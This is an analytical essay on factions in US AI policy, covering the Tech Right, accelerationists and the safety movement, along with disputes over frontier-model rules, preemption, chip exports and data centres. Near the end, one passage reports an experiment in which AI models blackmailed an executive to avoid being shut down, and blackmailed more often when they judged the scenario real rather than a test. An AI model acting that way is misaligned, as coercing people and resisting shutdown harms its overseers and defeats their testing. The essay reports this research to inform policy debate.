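# The Tech Right, the AI safety movement and tribalism in the AI policy debate

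## The camps and the policies they dispute

American AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders and local decisions that govern how companies build and run artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years the subject had drawn in investors, senators, pastors, teachers' unions and people who did not want a data centre near their homes.

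The people in this debate fall into loose camps. Accelerationists want companies to build and spread AI as fast as they can. The Tech Right is the investors, founders and officials who brought technological optimism and a preference for light regulation into the Republican coalition around 2024. The safety movement is a network of researchers, nonprofits, donors and some laboratory staff whose main worry is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp care more about present harm, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Populists of the right and the left oppose the industry in the name of workers, families and communities. A fair number of people fit two of these descriptions, or none.

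### Five policy questions

Much of the argument is about whether the law should make developers test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and disclose the results. The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, securing their models against theft and deciding when to release them or use them internally. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that the bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.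 Some on the right want more than audits. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) reports that in May 2026 over sixty self-described America First leaders, including the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, asked the White House to require government vetting of models before release.

Preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject, is a separate dispute over who writes the rules. A federal law can be a ceiling, which voids stricter state laws, or a floor, which leaves them standing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts at preemption by the Trump administration within a year, none of them a statute: an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing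 new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan called for a floor instead. That leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one.

Both sides of the dispute over chip exports claim their policy would help the US beat China. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want to deny China advanced AI chips, while the Tech Right wants to sell chips liberally so that other countries build on American technology. The dispute became public in January 2026 over the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to block advanced chips from reaching China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspiciously similar posts against the bill from more than a dozen conservative influencers.

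Data centres, which house the servers companies use to train and run their models, draw people with no view on frontier AI into the debate. These people complain about electricity bills, noise and land. New York became the first state to halt construction when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, is touring both Republican and Democratic districts to get the pause extended. An Annenberg survey of 1,320 people from the summer of 2026, cited in Gage's guide to AI politics, *The AI Factions*, found that 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. The building trades unions, whose members would get the construction work, oppose a general halt.

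The most drastic proposal is to stop developing more advanced AI, either temporarily or permanently. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, ethics researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing. By September 2026 a junior Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction had drawn 142 million views on X, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the laboratories' worst fear was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the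 midterm elections.

How hard politicians fight over these policies depends on salience, or how much voters weigh an issue when deciding how to vote. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that the Tech Right gets its way most easily where salience is low. Few people outside cryptocurrency care about its rules, so the rest of the Republican coalition was content to let the industry have the rules it wanted. AI used to be like that. Now it affects jobs and child safety, and on those issues the Tech Right has to fight or bargain with groups that command more votes. In the post-election edition of her guide, *The AI factions* (2026), Gage quotes an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Pollsters would not have thought to ask about this in 2022, though the figure probably overstates the issue's importance, since it is easy to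 say yes to a pollster who has just named it.

### Three maps and where they disagree

Writers who sort these people into camps have loyalties of their own. Kate Gage, who counts six factions, runs the Higher Ground Institute, which says it helps progressive organisations use new technology. Gage's staff biography lists eight years in the Obama administration. Justen's guide began as a talk for new AI journalists. Justen discloses working at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which takes money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has put more than $530 million into AI safety. The third account, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, appeared in August 2026 and covers only the right. Its tone is even, though the magazine is critical of Silicon Valley. Another of its essays warns that the "technological class" must not become the right's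 governing class by default.

| Camp | Gage | Justen | The American Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investors and their allies | Tech Right | Tech Right, successor to the online movement e/acc | Techno-optimists |
| People worried about catastrophe | AI Safety | AI safety | Outside its scope |
| People worried about present harm | AI Ethics | Ethics & Bias, or "Bluesky AI" | Outside its scope |
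| Populist right | MAGA Populists | MAGA Base | Skeptics |
| Populist left | AI Populists | Partly inside "Bluesky AI" | Outside its scope |
| In between | Pragmatists | No tribe | An unnamed middle camp, including most elected Republicans |

The three maps agree most firmly about the right. All of them show a small, rich, well-connected group in favour of speed, and a populist group that distrusts it. Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, attributes the split to conflicts AI creates among conservatives' desire for small government, wariness of technology corporations, and hopes of keeping American jobs and American supremacy. Gage and Justen also agree that the safety movement is feuding over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Yudkowsky's followers consider Anthropic hypocritical for building the thing it warns about, while people around Coefficient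 Giving think it may be the one careful company at the frontier. The two guides describe this feud in such similar words that they may not be independent sources.

Justen and Gage classify the left differently. Justen includes broad left-leaning opposition to AI in the ethics camp, while Gage treats the populist left as a separate faction because its members start from the question "who has power?" rather than "what is AI?". The distinction seems right, since someone can think chatbots are useful and still want to break up the company that sells them. A progressive strategist would also be the quickest to see it, and Gage expects many more progressive groups to join.

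Some organisations are hard to assign to a camp. The clearest case is Alliance for a Better Future. Gage lists it as an ally of the Tech Right, "a pro-AI group backing Republicans", and records its spending on Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. The American Conservative calls the same organisation socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, as a voice of the Skeptics. Littlejohn compares unconstrained AI to a runaway train. Gage relies on the group's spending and the magazine on what is said, but neither settles which camp the group belongs to, because a group from either camp might spend on Republican Senate candidates.

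OpenAI is also hard to place in a single camp. Its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to the Tech Right's election network, yet an OpenAI employee was the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that Gage classifies as AI Populist. Brockman also reportedly once organised a reading group for LessWrong, the forum where much of the safety movement began. It is disputed whether another group, Humans First, belongs with the populist right. It campaigns against data centres under an "America First" banner and is chaired by a Tea Party veteran, but conservative outlets have disavowed it and critics accuse it of being a front aligned with the left. A source told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

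A map of the debate depends as much on whose views are counted as on the mapmaker's politics. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI model to summarise the views of some 740 prominent X accounts from about 400,000 posts, then grouped the summaries into five clusters. These included "The High P(doom)ers" (people who put a high probability on catastrophe) and "The Open Source Democratizers". Neither populist camp has its own cluster, and someone who knew the debate only from those accounts would have been unlikely to predict the fight over data centres.

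The camps also use the same words to mean different things. In Gage's glossary, "safety" means preventing extinction to the safety movement, preventing discrimination to ethics researchers and protecting children to the populist right. The Tech Right takes it to mean regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should restrain. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) had already compared the term to "election integrity", which everybody supports but defines differently.

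### Why one line is not enough

Both accelerationists and "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect catastrophe, can expect AI to become enormously powerful. Commentators often place the two camps at opposite ends of a single line, which hides this shared belief. Yudkowsky has held it at both ends. In 1998, as Justen recounts, he declared that reaching the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "as fast as possible" was the interim meaning of life. He still expects enormously powerful AI, but he has lost confidence that anyone could make it benevolent and now wants AI development to stop.

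It also leaves out people who dislike AI but don't think it is very powerful. Justen remarks that left-wing critics on the social network Bluesky tend to be more hostile to AI products than people who think AI may end the world, who generally like technology and enjoy riding in driverless taxis.

*How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) offers an alternative, dividing the field into optimists and sceptics about regulation. It groups the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group, because both warned the British Parliament that large AI companies might capture their regulators. That agreement was real and surprising, but the scheme leaves out the institute's deep suspicion of corporate power in general. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, and the grouping makes the firm look better by associating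 it with an antitrust campaigner.

People are better sorted by how powerful they expect AI to become and how far they trust companies or government with it. Five well-known figures illustrate this, though their placements are judgements based on their public positions and are rougher on trust than on power.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, expects AI to become so powerful that it will save the world. He trusts companies and distrusts government, though his firm fears a "government-protected cartel" of large AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to be at least as powerful. He put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), and said that otherwise things would go "really, really great". He trusts a careful company enough to run one, but he also backs campaigns for binding rules on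 all AI companies.

Yudkowsky expects AI to be as powerful as anyone does, and he trusts no company to build such a system. He trusts government little more, except as the authority that would have to enforce a ban. Bannon's position is similar. He told Blaze Media that AI is the most important thing happening in the history of the species, he fears what he calls "technofeudalism", and he would give government the power to vet models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expects AI to be far less powerful than they do. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way that electricity was. Narayanan's level of trust is harder to judge. He co-wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, so he presumably takes companies' claims with some caution, but treating AI as normal also implies that ordinary institutions can cope with it.

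These two questions help explain why Bannon and Yudkowsky, who share almost no politics, can want the same company restrained, and why Andreessen and Amodei, who both expect great things from AI, pay for opposing election campaigns. But the questions don't cover disagreements about China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want to sell advanced chips to China. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks that The American Conservative describes as otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales.

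### Turning points, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse a statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- July 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws.
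- 11 December 2025: President Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 20 March 2026: the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor signs a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order that IAPP's *A view from DC* reads as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful models.
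- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish the FRONTIER Act.
- Summer 2026: New York becomes the first state to pause data centre construction.
- September 2026: an Anthropic employee's warning about extinction dominates the national conversation.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the House, and voters go against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan proposes letting stricter state laws stand alongside the FRONTIER Act.
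- Early December 2026: Congress prepares to hand the preemption question to a Democratic House in January.

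## The case made by accelerationists and the Tech Right

The accelerationist case took shape online nearly three years before anyone who held it worked in the White House. In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which he called a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name mocked effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. "We decided to troll them a bit," Beff said in a live audio conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023). By the end of 2023 he had been publicly identified as Guillaume Verdon, who, Fortune (2023) reported, had worked on quantum computing at Google. He later founded the computing start-up Extropic, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume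 Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

### From e/acc to the White House

The joke had a theory behind it, which Beff sets out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts with an idea from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter that draws energy from its surroundings tends to arrange itself so as to draw more. Beff treats life, evolution and intelligence as successive cases of this. Next he describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as the intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them uses them best. He bases his policy on Ronald Fisher's theorem in population genetics that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Beff argues that a regulator who makes companies behave alike reduces this variance and so slows the adaptation of the whole civilisation. He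 also accepts that the process may leave humans behind. He thinks intelligence will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars, and calls himself a post-humanist.

A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The objection is sound, because the universe's tendency towards something is no reason to want it. If the tendency is as strong as Beff believes, it also hardly needs a movement to help it along. Fisher's theorem is weak support too, since it concerns heritable differences between organisms in a stable environment, and companies that win customers aren't necessarily getting fitter in any way the public would welcome. The part of the case that holds up doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It is the economist Friedrich Hayek's older point that a central authority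 knows less than the many people it directs.

The movement reached a much larger audience in October 2023 through *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen left out the physics, kept the faith in markets and put Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron saints". 404 Media noted that he also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. He insisted in the manifesto that techno-optimism was "not a political philosophy" and that its followers came from the left as well as the right. Nine months after the manifesto appeared, he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump.

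By then the investors had several quarrels with President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission was suing cryptocurrency exchanges, including Coinbase, in which Andreessen's firm had invested. The Federal Trade Commission was fighting acquisitions by large technology companies, and venture funds make much of their money by selling start-ups to large companies. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, says Andreessen changed parties and donated millions because Biden tried to regulate the industry. Andreessen published his manifesto two weeks before the AI order, so the order can't have created his views, though it may have influenced which party he supported.

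Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the technology podcast *All-In*, as his "czar" for AI and crypto in December 2024. Sacks served as a special government employee, which let him keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures, but limited him to 130 days. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that 167 business days had passed by mid-September 2025. The White House replied that it counted only the days on which he did the czar's work. Counted that way, the 130 days lasted fourteen months, until his term ended on 26 March 2026 (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026).

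The main policy document of those months was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House launched with *All-In* as co-host. Dean Ball, an analyst who spent five months in the administration, was its main staff writer, according to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The White House told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centres and encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. It also told them to test frontier models for national security risks and support research into how models work inside. Leicht thinks the plan "genuinely delivers on some safety-relevant topics" and notes that the government endorsed it rather than Andreessen's manifesto, though he concedes that it isn't yet policy.

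Sacks kept his access after leaving. He became co-chair of the president's science council, and Basu (2026) notes in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and a second *All-In* host also sit on it. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in May 2026, officials considered a 90-day government review of frontier models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in AI.

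Sacks did not run all of the White House's AI policy. Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, was its "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Sriram Krishnan, who had worked under Sacks and helped shape the Action Plan, announced that he would leave at the end of June (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Trump's own position still hardened. In September he called fears of human extinction a hoax and ruled out a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). Later that month he and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews, which Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported as an agreement to "self-police".

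### The argument and its weak points

Accelerationists argue first that economic growth depends on technology. Andreessen counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture about 2% of the value their inventions create, with the rest going to everyone else. On this view, slowing a technology down harms the public far more than it harms the companies. Andreessen expects that slowing AI will lead to deaths from diseases and car crashes that it could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He gives nuclear power as an example of a deadly delay. He believes the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology must first be shown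 to be safe, kept it from replacing dirtier fuels.

Fortune (2023) asked in its review of the manifesto whether anyone was seriously calling for less AI in science and medicine. Hardly anyone was, but the models that might help to find drugs are increasingly the same general-purpose models that worry the safety movement. Nobody can pause one use without pausing the other, which weakens Fortune's objection.

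More seriously, Andreessen counts only the people who would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die in the world each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would save all of them, so that a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. If advanced AI might also kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average as long as it lowered that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by eight billion). If AI would save fewer people, the threshold is lower. So the charge of murder holds only if the risk is tiny or delay would barely reduce it.

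Ball expects AI to raise GDP a great deal but isn't sure that people will be better off. He thinks some evidence from bones and heights suggests that early farmers lived worse than the hunter-gatherers before them because landowners took the gains, though he warns that historians dispute this. He thinks GDP has tracked well-being under capitalism because owners needed workers, and that AI could end that need. Andreessen gives the textbook answer that technology makes workers more productive, so employers compete for them and wages rise. He adds that if machines ever did all the work, prices would fall almost to nothing. Two centuries of history support his claim about wages, but his claim about prices is a guess about an economy no one has seen, and low prices would do little for people with no income.

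Andreessen thinks there is almost no risk of AI causing a catastrophe. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in June 2023, describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He complains that people who predict disaster offer no testable hypothesis, no result that would prove them wrong and no way to know when danger is near.

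Andreessen's toaster comparison misses the point, because safety researchers fear software that very competently pursues the wrong objective, and software doesn't have to be alive to do that. A chess program isn't alive either, and it will still take its opponent's queen. His demand for a test is fairer, but it applies just as well to the claim that people will always control AI, and he names no result that would change his mind about that.

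Ball reaches a similar conclusion with a better argument. He puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80% or more, but doubts that it would seize power. Even a brilliant system would have to act through physical equipment that takes decades to replace, he argues, and a system that wanted power would gain more by trading than by fighting. He says businesses are the most successful conquerors of the modern era. He considers a rogue AI unlikely but not impossible. He also admits that a world with well-aligned AI would be hard to tell from one with badly aligned AI as long as both were creating wealth, which implies that several prosperous years would be weak evidence of safety.

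Accelerationists have an objection to AI rules that applies even if the danger is real. Andreessen borrows an economists' parable about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. He sees the same pattern in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the banking law that followed the financial crisis, because the banks it was meant to restrain are now bigger. Lawyers and audits cost a large company less per customer than they cost a start-up, so compliance rules favour companies that are already large. (Whether people who warn about AI want that result is a separate dispute.) Legislators can remove much of this advantage by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. Andreessen would answer that narrow rules don't stay narrow. He says governments and activists who won limits on the worst social media posts went on to demand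 limits on whatever speech they found threatening. That has happened in some places, but one industry's history can't establish that it is "an inevitability", as he claims.

The urgency in their case comes from competition with China. Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk" because he believes the Communist Party would use the technology to control China's population and export the system abroad. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Sacks's estimate that the United States was only six to nine months ahead. If he is right, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of that lead.

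That sum is right only if a month's wait before release is a month lost in the race. It may not be, because a laboratory can go on training its next model while officials examine the last one. An accelerationist could reply that late releases eventually slow research, because sales pay for the next model. This is plausible, but the delay would be much smaller than the sum implies. The Trump administration's emphasis on the race is also odd, given that Ball describes Trump as possibly the most dovish president on China for some time to come. Safety advocates invoke China too, to argue for regulation that would earn the public's trust, and Justen suggests asking which policy a speaker is using the race to promote.

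Instead of having government approve models in advance, Andreessen would rely on existing law, competition and AI itself to correct mistakes. Hacking, theft and building a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that isn't illegal. Police and security services can also use AI for defence. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that Sacks took this line in September 2026, leaving safety to the companies.

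Ball, who calls himself a sceptic of regulation, has given the sharpest reply to this. He told 80,000 Hours that if the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, he looks forward to suing al-Qaeda. Liability deters people who can be found, who care about being sued and who can pay for the damage, and someone who causes a pandemic might meet none of these conditions. Yet Ball still opposes most proposals to regulate in advance. "Regulation invites path dependency," he says, meaning that early rules are hard to undo and that no one yet understands the problem well enough to write good ones. His example is open models, which might turn out to limit the power of the largest AI companies. A law that discouraged them early could remove that limit before anybody knew it was needed. This seems the strongest part of the case, though it counts more against detailed rules than against disclosure, because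 a government that learns what companies are building is more likely to regulate well later.

### Who believes which part

Ball's record on California's laws follows that distinction. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophe and let the state's attorney general sue those that failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Ball supported its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His different positions probably reflect the same worry about path dependency applied to two quite different bills, rather than a change of mind. His support for SB 53 also separates him from Andreessen, who sees no need for new law.

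Andreessen and Verdon differ even more. Verdon expects machines to succeed humans as the carriers of intelligence and is content with that. Andreessen describes AI as a tool, writing that people "will always be the masters of technology" and that AI has no goals of its own. Critics who quote Verdon to discredit Andreessen are therefore attacking a view that Andreessen does not hold. The two also differ on concentrated power, at least in tone. Andreessen lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies, while Verdon, in the interview that Fortune reported, defended the influence of billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrency systems in which people who hold more coins get more say.

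Venture investors also have a financial reason to want light regulation. Andreessen Horowitz backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more the next year, according to figures that TIME cites. Start-ups gain from open models because they can build on them without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, accuses Sacks, who has extensive investments in AI and crypto, of steering policy to the industry's benefit. None of this makes the argument wrong. But Andreessen says that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", and he is badly placed to apply that test because his own firm profits when there is no alarm.

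Libertarian think tanks want less regulation of AI because they want less regulation of nearly everything. The Cato Institute, for example, has long opposed tariffs, which makes it an awkward ally for this administration. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children's safety, told The Daily Signal that the accelerationist side consisted of a small group who were really libertarian "plus the opportunistic tech community".

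Some of the money comes from people who don't belong to the right. Ron Conway, an investor close to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given to Democrats for years, and he helped start Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also fund. Chris Lehane, who took charge of OpenAI's policy work in 2024, made his name in Bill Clinton's White House. Such people want one permissive national rulebook and quick permits for data centres from Washington, and they could want the same from a Democratic president.

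### Influence without voters

Leicht's 2025 essay argues that this mixed group came to direct federal policy through a trade with Trump's movement. The Tech Right offered skilled people, business connections, economic credibility, a set of ideas and campaign money, though he thinks the money mattered less than people suppose. In return it got an unusually large say on issues that drew little public attention. The Christian right and the jobs populists bring voters in states that Republicans need, which makes their members hard to ignore in Congress. Software engineers are few and live mostly around San Francisco, and "Twitter gets no electoral votes". The Tech Right therefore picks fights in which its opponents are weak, as it did on chip exports, where it prevailed over national security officials who were already out of favour.

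The moratorium on state AI laws is a harder case for Leicht. He says the Tech Right did not fight for it in July 2025 because it saw that it would lose a loud public argument. Justen says Sacks and his allies tried to pass it and were beaten. Both accounts may be true of different weeks, but only the tactical retreat Leicht describes would show the political skill he credits them with.

Leicht uses the same reasoning to explain whom the Tech Right attacks. Sacks keeps his harshest words for effective altruists, although safety advocates mostly like technology and an accelerationist should be more offended by populists who want to protect jobs from it. Leicht argues that there are "no effective altruists in the GOP", so insulting them does Sacks no political harm. Had he dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same way, powerful Republican lawmakers would have begun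 asking what he was doing near the president. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher's alarmed resignation was "orchestrated", which fits this pattern.

It also fits other explanations. Verdon and his friends were mocking effective altruists in 2022 for reasons unrelated to the Republican coalition, so the hostility can't have begun with coalition politics. Leicht himself mentions old Silicon Valley quarrels and the safety movement's own mistakes. Accelerationists may also attack the safety movement simply because it has asked for rules on the companies and models they invest in. Leicht's theory better explains why the populists receive milder criticism. Testing it would require counting how often Sacks and his allies criticise each group, and on which subjects.

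Leicht expected the Tech Right to lose ground as voters began to care about AI, and events have partly tested that forecast. Voters did care by the summer of 2026, but Sacks could still get a presidential order weakened. Estes, a partisan who may be exaggerating, guesses that the groups out of step with the accelerationists make up more than 80% of Trump's base. Their numbers didn't prevent the change to the order. In Congress, where members answer to those voters, the moratorium had lost by 99 votes to 1. Leicht's reasoning about voter numbers seems to fit Congress well but the White House rather badly, because an adviser there needs to persuade only the president.

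Leicht didn't want safety advocates to welcome the Tech Right's fall, because he expected populists who understood the technology poorly to replace it. He urged a compromise on federal preemption and frontier safety while people who understood AI were still in charge. That advice became less persuasive in May 2026, when Bannon and his allies asked the White House to vet models before release and Sacks helped talk the president out of a 90-day review.

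## The case made by the safety movement

The safety advocates Leicht was advising share some intellectual roots with their opponents. Around 1995, a mailing list called the Extropians attracted transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Justen names three members who later became important: Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind; and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Most people on the list wanted the Singularity to come quickly, and Verdon's hope that intelligence will leave biology behind and spread to the stars would probably not have shocked them.

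### From a mailing list to the laboratories

Yudkowsky changed his mind while trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent. He published a technical agenda for "Friendly AI" in 2001 but never found an answer that satisfied him. He still helped people who wanted to build AI. At a party after the Singularity Summit of 2010, he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in their company within weeks. Six years later Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention, well before most of the Tech Right supported Trump.

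According to Justen, Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 to stop Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most intellectual work.) Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Bostrom's book was also part of the motive. In 2021 seven senior employees left OpenAI, reportedly because they didn't trust its leaders on safety, and founded Anthropic. People who feared AI therefore helped start three of the companies now racing to build it. Without them, others would probably have tried to build it anyway, but DeepMind would at least have had to find its money elsewhere.

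The safety movement got most of its own money through effective altruism. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates effective altruism's formal start to February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists first concentrated on extreme poverty, but some later began to give moral weight to people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so on this reasoning even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable. By about 2019, effective altruism's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, took longer to persuade. He published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and his foundation made AI risk an official cause only in 2016.

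Two documents brought these worries to the public in 2023. The Future of Life Institute used a letter in March to ask laboratories to pause, but none did. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed it along with the heads of the three leading laboratories. It contained no specific demands, which made it much easier for chief executives to sign.

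Justen thinks this publicity made the movement far larger than LessWrong and Open Philanthropy, and drew in people worried about job loss and concentrated power as well as extinction.

### Five steps to binding rules

The safety movement argues that AI may come to surpass people at most intellectual work, and that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. It adds that competition rewards developers who hurry and that some failures can't be undone. It concludes that governments need binding rules before the dangerous systems exist, though anyone who rejects one of these premises can reject the conclusion.

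In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) objects to the first step of the argument. She treats superintelligence as speculative hype with cult-like beliefs behind it, and notes that SpaceX used the prospect to sell its shares. She describes the imagined machine as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions on superintelligence make it harder to hold anyone to account.

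The safety argument, however, assumes only a machine that is better at research, programming and persuasion than the people supervising it, not one that is sentient or omnipotent. AI's progress since 2023 has made this assumption much easier to defend, and even some sceptics of regulation, such as Ball, accept it. Investors gain from a forecast like this, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

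The claim about training is harder to settle. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well, rather than writing goals into it. They then have to guess from its behaviour what it has learned. An honest model can get the same score as one that has learned to look honest during tests.

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several developers were each given control of an invented company's email account. Messages in the account revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

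Sceptics reply that the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways out, and that they knew of no such case in real use. Both points are correct, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a real workplace. But nobody had trained these models to blackmail people, and their safety training had not prevented it. In a follow-up, Claude resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. Tests may therefore make models look safer than they are.

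Some of the people responsible for fixing this problem say they can't yet fix it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Jacobin's hostile critique, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), agrees that there is no technical road map to safe AI, and cites this as a reason not to spend charitable money on the problem. The lack of a road map is a fair argument against research grants, but it strengthens the case for regulation.

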